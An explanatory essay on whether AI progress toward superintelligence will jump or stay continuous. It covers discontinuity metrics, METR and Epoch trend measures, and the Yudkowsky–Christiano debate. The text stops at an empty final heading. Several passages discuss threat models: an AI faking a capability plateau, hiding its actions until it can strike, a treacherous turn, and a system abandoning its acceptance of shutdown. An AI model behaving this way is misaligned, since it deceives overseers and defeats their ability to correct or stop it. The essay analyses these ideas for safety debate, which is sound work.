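# The dispute over sudden jumps in AI progress and what they prove about AI risk

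## What counts as a discontinuity, and how the argument began

The dispute over discontinuity in AI progress is about the path from today's AI to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best humans at virtually every mental task. On the jump view, a sudden, large gain in general ability is likely along the way. On the fast-continuous view, progress will follow existing trends or steepen them without a break, though it may become very fast. Many people on both sides think advanced AI could end in catastrophe. They disagree about how much warning humanity will get, and about whether developers can learn from mistakes with weaker systems how to achieve alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or humanity intend. People who hold the normal-technology view are somewhat outside this dispute. They expect human and institutional limits to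 keep AI's effects gradual even if its abilities grow quickly.

The participants have often used "fast", "sudden" and "discontinuous" interchangeably, but the words mean different things. A fair amount of the disagreement is hard to follow without distinguishing them.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, gives the most usable definition of a discontinuity. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can) defines it as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above what past progress would lead one to expect. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the old trend would have needed to deliver the same improvement.

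size in years = (actual score − trend score) ÷ trend growth per year

Suppose scores on some test rose by 4 points a year for a decade and stood at 60 two years ago. On that trend, today's score would be 68. If a new system scores 88, it is 20 points above the trend, which is five years of progress at the old rate, so this is a five-year discontinuity. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gets the same number by taking all the progress since the last data point (28 points, or seven years' worth) and subtracting the two years that passed. Oddly, this means that a field that stalls for a century and then makes up the lost ground overnight has no discontinuity.

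The group calls discontinuities of ten years or more substantial and those of a hundred years or more large. Its 2007 example from computer chess was a discontinuity of a little over five years.

Identifying a discontinuity takes judgement about what the earlier trend was and which measure to use. AI Impacts' researchers treated a series as a straight line or an exponential unless it was very clearly something else. When a series jumped twice in a row, they generally took the faster pace as the new trend. They reserved the word "robust" for clear departures from an established pattern, since it isn't very surprising when a point misses a line that never fitted well. The choice of measure matters because anyone can construct one that jumps. The group's own example is seltzer deliveries to a particular street, after one household discovered which shop sold it cheapest. Every measure also makes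 an infinitely large jump when it first leaves zero, so AI Impacts excludes those cases.

### Steep curves without a break

A discontinuity is a break from the previous trend. It differs from a high rate of progress, and both differ from a short calendar time. A craft that has improved slowly for centuries can have a fifty-year discontinuity, a jump equal to fifty years of progress at the earlier rate, and still leave people decades to adjust. Progress can also stay exactly on trend and go from clumsy to superhuman in a week.

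Breaks in progress and calendar time bear on different worries. A break matters most for whether the weaker systems that researchers have studied resemble the dangerous one that comes next, while calendar time matters for whether a government can pass a law in time. One company could gain an unstoppable lead through a break, but it might also gain one through unbroken progress so fast that a few months of secrecy give it a large advantage. Slow, unbroken progress could cause the least alarm, because people may get used to each change as it arrives.

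Continuous progress can still be very fast, as a made-up example shows. If a system's ability after t years is 10 ÷ (10 − t), it starts at 1 and reaches 2 after five years, 4 after seven and a half, and 8 after eight and three quarters. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the tenth takes about three and a half days. The curve has no jumps, and a forecaster who knew the formula would have predicted every point, so the discontinuity is zero throughout.

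A forecaster who has seen only the first five years might draw a straight line through the start and end of that period. The line gives 2.75 at the point where the real value is 8, a discontinuity of 26 years. An exponential curve through the same two points gives a discontinuity of about six years. Whether progress was continuous therefore depends partly on the trend used for comparison, so two people can look at the same data and disagree.

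The same curve is a crude model of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each gain helps produce the next. Its yearly growth equals the square of its current level, divided by ten. Recursive self-improvement doesn't produce a jump on its own, though people often cite it as the main reason to expect one. AI Impacts grants that such a loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last, but adds that sufficiently fast growth would look much like one to people living through it. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019), an essay on the continuous side, argues that by the time anyone has a machine that far surpasses human thinkers, somebody will already have one that nearly does, so the new machine's advantage over humanity and its existing machines combined will be modest.

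The self-improvement loop produces a real discontinuity only if there is a threshold. Perhaps AI systems below some level of skill find a few improvements to their own design and then run out, while systems just above it keep finding more. Nuclear chain reactions have a threshold like this, but people who expect a jump need a separate argument that AI research does too.

*Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* also gives a real example of fast, continuous progress. In 2014 generative adversarial networks, a kind of image-making program, produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces. By late 2018 they produced nearly photographic ones, and no single project had leapt far ahead of the others. The essay acknowledges that continuous progress can still create large differences in power. Rifles improved a little each decade, but nations that could manufacture them had a great advantage over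 those that couldn't. The essay concludes that if AI progress is continuous, people could deal with misbehaving systems as they appear, and a failure would probably look more like a bad product launch, such as that of Windows Vista, than a sudden conquest of the world.

That conclusion depends on there being intermediate systems between the harmless one and the lethal one. *Continuity Assumptions*, an essay from June 2022, makes this its central point. It starts with two drawings of a cliff, one a true step and the other a slope so steep that it looks like a step from a distance. Only the slope has systems partway up, for example some that have begun to deceive their developers but are still bad at it. Researchers can catch those, study them and try out remedies.

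One reader of the essay objected that progress could be continuous and still too fast to help. A new learning method might take a program from nothing to the level of a preschooler in its first 24 hours and to superintelligence in the next 24. The author replied that sensible developers would be watching and would stop the training around human level. Another reader asked how developers would know the AI had reached that level if it had reason to fake a plateau. The exchange seems to expose a weakness in the argument. Continuous progress helps only if developers are monitoring it and are willing to stop, so the argument depends on their behavior as much as on the shape of the curve.

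### What a straight line means on the two main measures

Much of the recent evidence about trends comes from two measures, and a straight line means something different on each.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. It exists because benchmarks wear out. Within months or a few years the best models score near 100%, so no one test covers a long stretch of progress. The statistics behind the index come from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

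expected score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and α governs how abruptly scores climb from nearly nothing to nearly everything. A computer then searches for the values that best reproduce the real results, which in their case were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still go on one scale, because other models link the tests they did take.

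The ECI's units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Only the gaps between scores are meaningful. Under this formula, ten more points multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor whether a model goes from 100 to 110 or from 140 to 150. A straight line on the ECI therefore means that the best models gain an equal amount of capability, in that sense, each year. Ho and colleagues did not use dates or computing power in the fit, so they did not build in the straight line they found. That line doesn't imply that usefulness or danger also rises in a straight line.

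The other measure, the task time horizon, comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it is calculated. METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the curve crosses 50%.

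The horizon measures task length by how long people take, not by how long an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish much faster than the humans did. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so an AI with a two-hour horizon may do much better or worse on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

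METR looks for straight lines on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step upward is a doubling. Such a line means exponential growth with a constant doubling time, which one of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), puts at six to seven months over the long run. The two measures are reasonably consistent. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so a straight line on the index matched exponential growth in the horizon.

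Neither is precise enough to detect a small jump. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Even the older, tighter error bars extended about a factor of two each way. At the long-run rate, a factor of two is half a year of progress, so the uncertainty about a single model could hide a jump of that size. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

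A trend can also steepen without a discontinuity. METR's author thinks there is a good argument that AGI would have an infinite time horizon, in which case the trend line must eventually curve upward even without a sudden jump. A jump and a steeper trend can also occur together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and which first appeared in September 2024. On three of four measures, the best description was a one-off rise plus a trend two to three times steeper than that of other models. Only the one-off rise is a candidate for a discontinuity, because the steeper trend is a change of rate. But anyone who kept comparing new models with the old trend would see what looked like a larger jump every month.

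AI Impacts' thresholds are poorly suited to recent AI progress. According to Epoch AI, the best reasoning models have gained 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 for the best non-reasoning models. At the current rate, a ten-year discontinuity would be a jump of 140 points, but the total gain from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was 36. A one-year jump of 14 points is about the difference between OpenAI's o3-pro and its GPT-5.5 Pro. A jump of that size might matter a great deal and still be far too small for a historian of technology to record.

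Extending a trend also has a limit that better data would not remove. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the method assumes continuity, so it cannot predict a break. A straight trend line up to today is some evidence about how AI progress tends to go, but it can't by itself refute the view that the trend will break.

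### From Good's machine to the 2025 book

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in 1965. He argued that a machine far better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The phrase now means a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress driven by recursive self-improvement. Good doesn't say in this passage whether the explosion would break a trend or only steepen one, so both camps can cite it.

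In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the matter on the blog they shared, *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky expected that one AI system improving itself could leave the rest of the world behind in weeks or even hours, an outcome he called FOOM. Hanson thought growth would spread across many competing projects, and that software copies of human brains might well come first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then carried the idea of an abrupt takeoff to a much larger audience. ("Takeoff" is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability.)

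Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who shared many of Yudkowsky's worries, disagreed with him on this point in "Takeoff speeds" in February 2018. He called a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Even a slow takeoff would therefore involve growth of about 19% a year over four years, several times the world economy's normal rate.

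Tom Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) argued that the case for worrying about AI had largely changed. In his reading, *Superintelligence* relied on a discontinuity at several points. A sudden jump would let a single system gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and it would rule out solving alignment by trial and error. It would also make a "treacherous turn" likely, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough not to, because without a jump people would first see weaker systems try to deceive them and fail. Christiano and Katja Grace of AI Impacts no longer relied on a jump but still worried about alignment, while others had moved to concerns about misuse, war between great powers, or competition eroding human values. Adamczewski noted that the newer arguments were generally less detailed, and that it was often unclear which of them actually motivated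 people's concern.

One reader objected that many people who worry about a jump think it less likely than not, but prepare for it anyway because so much is at stake. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, from January 2019, had listed some milder possible explanations for the shift, including that people had misread the original arguments, or that proponents had overstressed some of their beliefs, so that only the emphasis had changed.

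Sammy Martin answered the claim along similar lines in February 2020. He argued that confidence in a jump had fallen but the basic assumptions had survived. In the old argument about self-improvement, AI that exceeds humans at everything relevant can improve itself quickly, so reaching that level is sufficient for very rapid progress. Christiano accepted this, and the remaining disagreement was about what happens before then, including whether the world will already have changed a great deal.

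This is a good answer to the charge that the field had swapped one theory for another. It does less to defend the specific claims that Adamczewski said depended on the jump, especially the claim that nobody could learn by trial and error. Martin conceded part of this. He thought that schemes in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones would probably fail if progress jumped, but could work if it was fast and continuous.

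Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the question again at length in a series of written conversations in late 2021. *Continuity Assumptions* reports very little progress in resolving their disagreement, and suggests that such intuitions come from a lifetime of doing mathematics and science in a certain way, so a few new data points will not change them. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers, and discussion of the book revived the argument over whether the case for catastrophe depends on a sudden jump.

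## The case for expecting a sudden jump

The best-known holders of the jump view, Yudkowsky and Soares, both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a passage-by-passage discussion of Christiano's "Takeoff speeds" (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Yudkowsky wrote that he mainly expected economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds, with no boom in between.

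Yudkowsky accepts that inventions have precursors. An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, it was almost critical. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but none was an aircraft that flew at a fifth of the Flyer's speed. He thinks people who expect smooth progress fail to distinguish the technology, the thinking ability it produces, and the effect of that ability on the world. The technology can improve steadily while the effects jump. For example, an AI that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators has good reason to wait until it can hide everything before it strikes.

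Four partly independent arguments support this expectation. Yudkowsky has complained that whenever he sketches one concrete scenario, people treat it as if his whole view depended on it.

### From chimpanzees to humans

A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has largely the same parts. Natural selection can't have added very many genes since the two lineages split, yet humans have travelled to the moon and chimpanzees can't do anything comparable. Yudkowsky infers that for some possible designs of a mind, a modest change brings a great deal of new ability all at once. AI developers are also searching among possible designs, so they may come across a change like that.

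He is most impressed by how widely the new ability spread. Evolution shaped human brains for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans. The same brains could also build nuclear power plants, which takes physics, chemistry and metallurgy that no ancestor practised. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), adds that the change is visible in measurable trends. A plot of the greatest speed, altitude or cargo that any animal had managed in the air would bend sharply once humans began building machines.

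Christiano objects that evolution didn't select for technological ability. Chimpanzees are nearly useless at technology because nothing selected them for it, so it isn't surprising if a few simple changes would make them far better at it. If a breeder had spent several million years selecting apes for their ability to learn from each other and make tools, the apes would probably have improved gradually. AI developers are in the breeder's position because they keep checking whether their systems are useful. If general ability is valuable, it should therefore appear early in a weak form and improve from there.

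*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay on this exchange, separates the objection into two claims. One is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had been selecting for cultural ability all along. The other is that people will keep selecting AI systems for whatever makes them more capable. In a comment on the essay, one reader pointed out that for this to work, developers only need to aim at usefulness throughout, and needn't be any cleverer than evolution.

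Yudkowsky agreed that the curve should look at least somewhat different when somebody is aiming for generality, and that gradient descent, the step-by-step error correction that trains neural networks, should make it a bit smoother. But he called the rest an argument from ignorance, because if evolution is a poor guide, we have lost our one real example and still don't know what the curve for AI looks like. He also argued that evolution skipped the stage of animals with a tenth of humanity's impact mainly because of how intelligence works, rather than because of evolution's aims.

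That last step seems weak. Yudkowsky asks where to find a primate that can drive a car with only ten times a human's accident rate. But evolution never selected primates for driving, so the absence of such a primate is very weak evidence that one couldn't exist.

It is also unclear how much of the gap is due to individual brains. There are far more humans than chimpanzees, and language lets humans accumulate knowledge over generations. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, acknowledges that the more of the gap population size or writing explains, the less individual brains explain. If culture was a gain that a species makes only once, an AI trained on human writing has already made much of it. Soares says he often hears this reply but chooses not to argue the point. The chimpanzee argument is therefore a good reason to think a jump is possible, but a much weaker reason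 to think AI developers will run into one.

### A missing component

Perhaps general reasoning needs several components working together, and AI systems have all but one of them. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky sketched how humans might have emerged this way. In his sketch, chimpanzees already have perception, some imagination, a stock of concepts, memory for events and memory for skills, and adding some ability to reflect produces a human. An AI that acquired the missing component would have a further advantage, because its owners could give it a hundred times as much hardware and run some of its thoughts ten thousand times as fast.

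The case for expecting a sudden jump rests mainly on two premises. The first is that existing systems lack some of the machinery a scientist uses to model the world, invent hypotheses and test them. The second is that the missing skills depend on shared machinery, so a system would lack nearly all of them until it gained that machinery, and then it would have nearly all of them. If the skills were unrelated, developers would add them one at a time and progress would be gradual.

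On this view, a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights may have far less than 95% of the ability of one with all 20. Yudkowsky compares this to business, where no earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value, and no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

Christiano calls this the "secret sauce" argument and doubts it because few technologies have worked that way. He thinks past AI applications depended relatively little on single key insights. A short post called *Discontinuous paths* raises a related doubt. It accepts that copying a human brain into software might cause a jump, since engineers would in effect be taking a finished technology. But people also expect a jump from AI that humans design themselves, for entirely different reasons, and the post considers this an odd coincidence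 unless something connects the two.

Yudkowsky answered with a list of cases, including fission weapons, the Wright brothers and the transformer, which is the network design behind modern language models. He also named two DeepMind programs, AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2. AlphaGo contained only a little that was new in AI but still broke the trend in the board game Go, and AlphaFold 2 predicted protein shapes far better than specialists in the field had expected. The two programs show that a new combination of mostly known parts can break a trend on one task, but the argument is about a component that would improve performance on nearly every task.

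Another problem is that nobody can say what the missing component is. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5*, written around the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, states with certainty that something is missing but doesn't identify it. It suggests memory, continuous learning, judgement and insight as candidates, but all are debatable. ChatGPT, for example, already had a form of memory. If abilities like these come in degrees, developers will probably add them gradually.

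In 2021 Yudkowsky described the products of gradient descent as a kind of pseudo-intelligence, built from memorised shallow patterns, that didn't generalise much beyond its data. That described many systems fairly at the time, but it doesn't fit the several systems that settled famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. The best recent candidate for a missing component is probably the training behind reasoning models, which had a large effect on Epoch AI's measures but didn't bring every capability at once. Proponents of the jump view can reply that the real missing component is still to come, and it is hard to see what evidence would rule that out.

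### Returns on thinking

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper is the most detailed argument that recursive self-improvement has the kind of threshold a true jump requires. He asks how much thinking ability an AI gains by using its thinking to improve itself.

Christiano argued that AI with a modest talent for improving itself will come before AI with a great one. Yudkowsky answered that "before" might mean a month or an hour, and he used nuclear chain reactions to illustrate how a small difference can have a large effect. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If a pile starts with a thousand neutrons, then after ten thousand generations a k of 0.999 leaves essentially none, while a k of 1.001 gives about 22 million.

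The paper describes three possibilities for AI.

| k | Yudkowsky's name | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Fizzle | Each round of improvement yields less than the last, and progress stalls |
| Slightly above 1 | Combustion | AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy |
| Well above 1, with quick reinvestment | Explosion | One AI improves itself until it far surpasses everyone |

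Self-improvement would fizzle out if results grew only with the logarithm of effort. A million units of work would then yield 6 units of improvement (using base-10 logarithms). Reinvesting those 6 units would raise the total to about 6.000003, so continuing would be pointless.

Yudkowsky's main evidence against a fizzle is the fossil record. If improvements to the brain had become much harder to find as brains got better, each step toward modern humans should have taken far longer than the one before. But evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Evolution worked by blind trial and error, whereas an AI could use its intelligence to redesign itself, which no human ancestor could do.

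He draws a second conclusion from the fact that brains grew. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. When a mutation let a brain do the same thinking with less tissue, natural selection could have favored a smaller brain that used less energy. Brains instead grew over millions of years, so better mental "software" must have made additional "hardware" more worthwhile, just as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light. For an AI, better algorithms and more computers could likewise each increase the value of the other.

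He therefore expects that a self-improving AI will either get stuck without outside help or take off, and that few systems will stay in between for long. He calls this "bottleneck or breakthrough".

Hanson thought this relied too much on abstractions that nobody had measured. He preferred to extend well-documented growth curves, and in his own model of an economy run by software copies of human brains, output already doubled every month to a year. Yudkowsky replied that those curves describe a world in which human brains do all the research. An old pattern can fail when its causes change, a point economists call the Lucas critique. Computer chips, for instance, improved at a steady pace while human engineers designed them, and there is no reason for the pace to stay the same once AI systems running on those chips take over the work. He also noted that people choose different historical curves,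 each thinking their own choice obvious, and get different answers.

Yudkowsky is right that the old curves may not last, but this doesn't establish the value of k. He admitted that his model made only vague, qualitative predictions. The evidence also comes from a single lineage, and the most recent part of it is mixed. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and he allows that the benefits of larger brains may have levelled off in recent evolutionary history.

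His nuclear example also shows how much a delay can slow growth. Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago, which in December 1942 became the first to go critical, had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow because 0.6% of the neutrons came out late and the pile couldn't keep going without them. With the same k and no need for the late neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi pulled out the control rod in small steps, watched the instruments, and shut the pile down after 28 minutes.

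AI research has slow steps of its own, such as training runs and large experiments. Yudkowsky's scenario assumes that an AI could avoid most of them by rewriting its code or renting more computers, without waiting for new chip factories. If most of the gains required months of training instead, k could pass 1 and produce only a steepening trend. The argument for a jump therefore needs short delays as well as high returns, and the fossil record gives no evidence about the delays. Yudkowsky would add, fairly, that Fermi could be so careful only because he understood neutrons, and nobody understands minds that well.

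### The sharp left turn

Soares combines the jump with a claim about alignment. His "sharp left turn" is the point at which an AI's abilities start to work well far outside the situations it was trained in, while its good behaviour doesn't carry over. The argument has four steps:

1. At some point a team trains an AI whose skills extend to fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, well enough that it could threaten the world more or less alone.
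2. Many kinds of training teach the same general lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, because those lessons have a simple logical structure behind them, much as arithmetic does. Systems that get good enough tend to slide toward them.
3. No similar force pulls a system toward the goals its developers had in mind. The general lessons work equally well for almost any goal.
4. Whatever its goal, a capable system is more likely to achieve it if nobody switches it off. It therefore has a reason to abandon trained habits such as accepting shutdown.

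Soares's main analogy is again human evolution. Natural selection gave people hunger and sexual desire because these usually helped spread their genes. When people became able to reason about spreading their genes, they didn't adopt it as their aim. They kept the same desires and invented condoms, which let them have sex without conceiving.

He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains its AI on games and simulations. The AI learns to let certain characters remove it from a game, to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft, and to answer moral questions correctly. The developers conclude that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities generalise, along with whatever they taught it about forming accurate beliefs, but its willingness to let them shut it down does not.

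This doesn't require recursive self-improvement. Soares points out that humans left the other animals far behind without being able to redesign their own minds.

Steven Byrnes's review *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* quotes a critic who expects abilities to grow fairly smoothly. Developers would gain experience with each generation of models, and could add whatever turned out to be missing to the training data or to the written rules for the model's behaviour. The critic didn't promise that this would work, and made an exception for recursive self-improvement without a human involved. In a paraphrase he admitted was uncharitable, Byrnes replied that the critic was arguing there would never be a sharp left turn because there hadn't been one yet.

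This is a reasonable complaint, but Soares has the opposite problem. He says in advance that a model's good answers to moral questions are not much evidence either way, and he admits that people who doubt his view now will probably go on doubting it until it is too late. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could seeing AI pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, but he only hopes to recognise those thresholds when he sees them. Original research in mathematics might be one, but he never specified any, so nobody can hold him to them.

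Some people argue the reverse, that alignment generalises farther than abilities do. A model trained on a great deal of human writing may well understand what people would want in an unfamiliar situation long before it can bring it about. Byrnes, who ends up mostly pessimistic, thinks the two sides disagree partly because one imagines an AI under close supervision and the other imagines an AI acting largely on its own. Only the first of Soares's four steps involves a jump, and the other three could be true of an AI that improved gradually, which matters for whether the case for catastrophe requires a jump.

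### The village idiot and Einstein

Enough time has passed to test one forecast associated with the jump view. In a draft book chapter from August 2006, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that the range from village idiot to Einstein "fits into a small dot on the range from amoeba to human". His 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* shows this in a diagram, with mouse, chimpanzee, village idiot and Einstein all near the left end of a line that continues far to the right. He reasoned that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts and perhaps some minor genetic differences, whereas a chimpanzee's brain design is much further from both. When he showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein belonged way off on the right.

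The essay doesn't mention time, but in a later part of his 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky pictures an AI crossing the small gap from below the village idiot to beyond Einstein in about a month. That makes it natural to read the diagram as a forecast that AI would pass Einstein almost immediately after reaching the village idiot's level. Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) treated the diagram as a lesson about AI timelines, and many of Yudkowsky's readers understood it the same way.

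MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) similarly states that in board games and protein structure prediction, AI spent "little or no time" at the level of top human professionals. Within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Progress was much slower in chess, where a program was already playing in human tournaments in 1967 but no computer won a match against a reigning world champion until 1997.

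Language models have been somewhere in between. In 2025, when someone wrote online that the diagram had turned out completely wrong, Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, and later confirmed that he meant the time it would take. He put it at less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey, or about five years. He said AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both released in 2024. He also noted that he had won a bet against his peers on this point.

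Critics answer that a few years is far longer than the weeks or hours he talked about in 2008, and that his circle's other predictions relied on the shorter timescale. Some think the diagram was wrong from the start, because people with very similar brains differ enormously in what they can do.

Some of his defenders say that the diagram was only ever about brain design, which fits the 2008 essay but not the 2006 chapter. Others say that language models quickly reach an ordinary human level by imitating ordinary human writing, but that further progress is harder because there is much less brilliant writing to imitate. Still others think that current AI lacks the kind of intelligence the diagram was about and makes up for it with enormous knowledge. If they are right, the forecast hasn't been tested yet, and results so far are not evidence for or against it.

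The results of 2026 make the test easier to score, at least for mathematics. Alexander once illustrated a sudden takeoff with a hypothetical AI that is as smart as a cow on January 1 and has proved the Riemann hypothesis by February 1. The Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI in November 2026, which can serve as a rough date for AI reaching Einstein's level in mathematics.

The starting dates are more arguable. One critic of the forecast put GPT-2, from February 2019, at about the chimpanzee's level and GPT-4, from March 2023, above the village idiot's. On those dates, AI took 49 months to get from chimpanzee to village idiot and another 44 to get to Einstein. If o1 was the village idiot, as Yudkowsky suggested, the two stretches are 67 and 26 months. The diagram implies that the second stretch should be tiny compared with the first, but on both sets of dates it is far from tiny and much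 longer than a month.

Yudkowsky's argument is stronger against people who expected AI to spend decades within the human range, because two to four years is very quick by that standard. But the comparison only works for mathematics and a few similar fields, since the same systems can still be worse than an ordinary employee at other work. MIRI itself expects weak AI systems to have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, and such systems can't be placed at a single point on Yudkowsky's line.

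## The case for fast but continuous progress

Christiano has been the best-known defender of the fast-continuous view since 2018. According to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano took the position over from Hanson, revisited some of Hanson's old arguments and added new ones. Christiano calls the takeoff he expects "slow", but he thinks weaker AI systems will already have transformed the world by the time anyone builds a very powerful one, so people will be dealing with superintelligence while everything around them is changing. On the jump view, they might face it in a world much like that of 2018.

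Christiano concludes that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world sooner. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous. He said that people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence to arrive later, so measured from today, they expect the large effects later.

### A worse version comes first

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argues that it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, and that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as large an effect. If both claims are true, somebody will build the worse version first and profit from it. Christiano thinks that even this version would almost certainly have let its owner dominate the world of 2018, but that it won't do so when it arrives, because by then other people will have systems nearly as good.

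Investors have a strong reason to start early. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train a weaker AI that could still transform the world, because its owner would earn enormous profits for those six months. The same reasoning applies to the six months before that.

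AI Impacts uses an invented example about guns to explain why early effort tends to remove jumps. Suppose a gun that fires bullets at just over 500 metres per second is a hundred times as useful as one that fires them slightly slower, and today's guns fire them at 100. Manufacturers who know this will pay almost a hundred times as much to build the faster gun, so they will build it while it is still very expensive. The speed of guns may jump, but what a buyer gets for the money hardly changes. The group presents this as a theoretical argument and doesn't know how well the evidence supports it.

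The fast-continuous view predicts smooth progress on things that many people are working hard to improve, such as profit or value for money. It predicts much less about technical measures that few people care about.

Some people expect a jump because software is easy to copy, so the first human-level AI could be running on a huge number of machines soon after it is finished. AI Impacts compares this to a new audio player, which can also spread to millions of computers at once, but on each of them replaces a slightly worse one. It is hard to see how copying could create a jump, though it can make an existing one bigger.

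Christiano applies the same idea to recursive self-improvement. In his September 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, he asked why AI would overtake human researchers only once it could double its ability in ten seconds, rather than when doubling still took a year. He expects AI to start contributing more to research than humans do when the two are about equally fast.

Suppose, for illustration, that human researchers produce one unit of progress a year, and that AI produces an eighth of a unit in the first year and doubles its output every year. Total progress per year over the first six years is 1.125, 1.25, 1.5, 2, 3 and 5 units. The pace picks up noticeably around the fourth year, when AI's output matches the humans', but there is no sudden jump. After that, AI may also shorten its own doubling time. Christiano suggested that once AI had doubled the speed of AI research, it might take only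 another six months to double it again, and three months to double it once more. So he expects something like an intelligence explosion, but he thinks people will be able to watch it build up.

He allows for one exception. If people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or can't for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day change their minds, he thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely, because nobody would have been working to fill the gap beforehand.

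On the same day as Christiano's essay, Grace (2018) published *Will AI see sudden progress?*, which lists reasons to expect a jump. She didn't find any of them very compelling either, but she noted that many people who had thought about the subject disagreed with her, and concluded she was probably missing something.

### Doublings of the world economy

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether the world economy doubles in four years before it doubles in one. He extends the test to longer periods, so an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling, and so on. Anyone can apply this general test to past growth.

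AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied Christiano's test to historical estimates of world output. It found only two periods that fail. Between 4000 and 3000 BC, output doubled in a thousand years, although it had never before doubled in as few as four thousand. Output also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, apparently without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years, but the records for that period are sparse. The Industrial Revolution passes the test. A takeoff that failed it would therefore be the first failure in about five thousand years.

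This somewhat supports Christiano, though perhaps less than it seems. The world economy has sped up dramatically only a few times, and one of the two exceptions coincides with the start of farming. That won't much reassure anyone who thinks advanced AI will matter as much as farming did.

Economic output is also a flawed measure of AI progress. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually but have no major effect on output until shortly before it transforms everything. Measured by GDP, the takeoff would then be fast even though the technology had improved slowly. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* likewise argues that people rely too much on GDP in this debate.

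Yudkowsky argues that AI's abilities could improve without raising economic output much. He says researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the wait is bureaucracy, so an AI that designs one in an hour changes very little. He expects regulation and slow adoption to hold growth near its usual rate until an AI is powerful enough to ignore the regulators. If he is right about the regulators, the world could fail Christiano's test without any jump in what AI can do, because the test depends on adoption as well as ability.

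### Jumps in 38 past technologies

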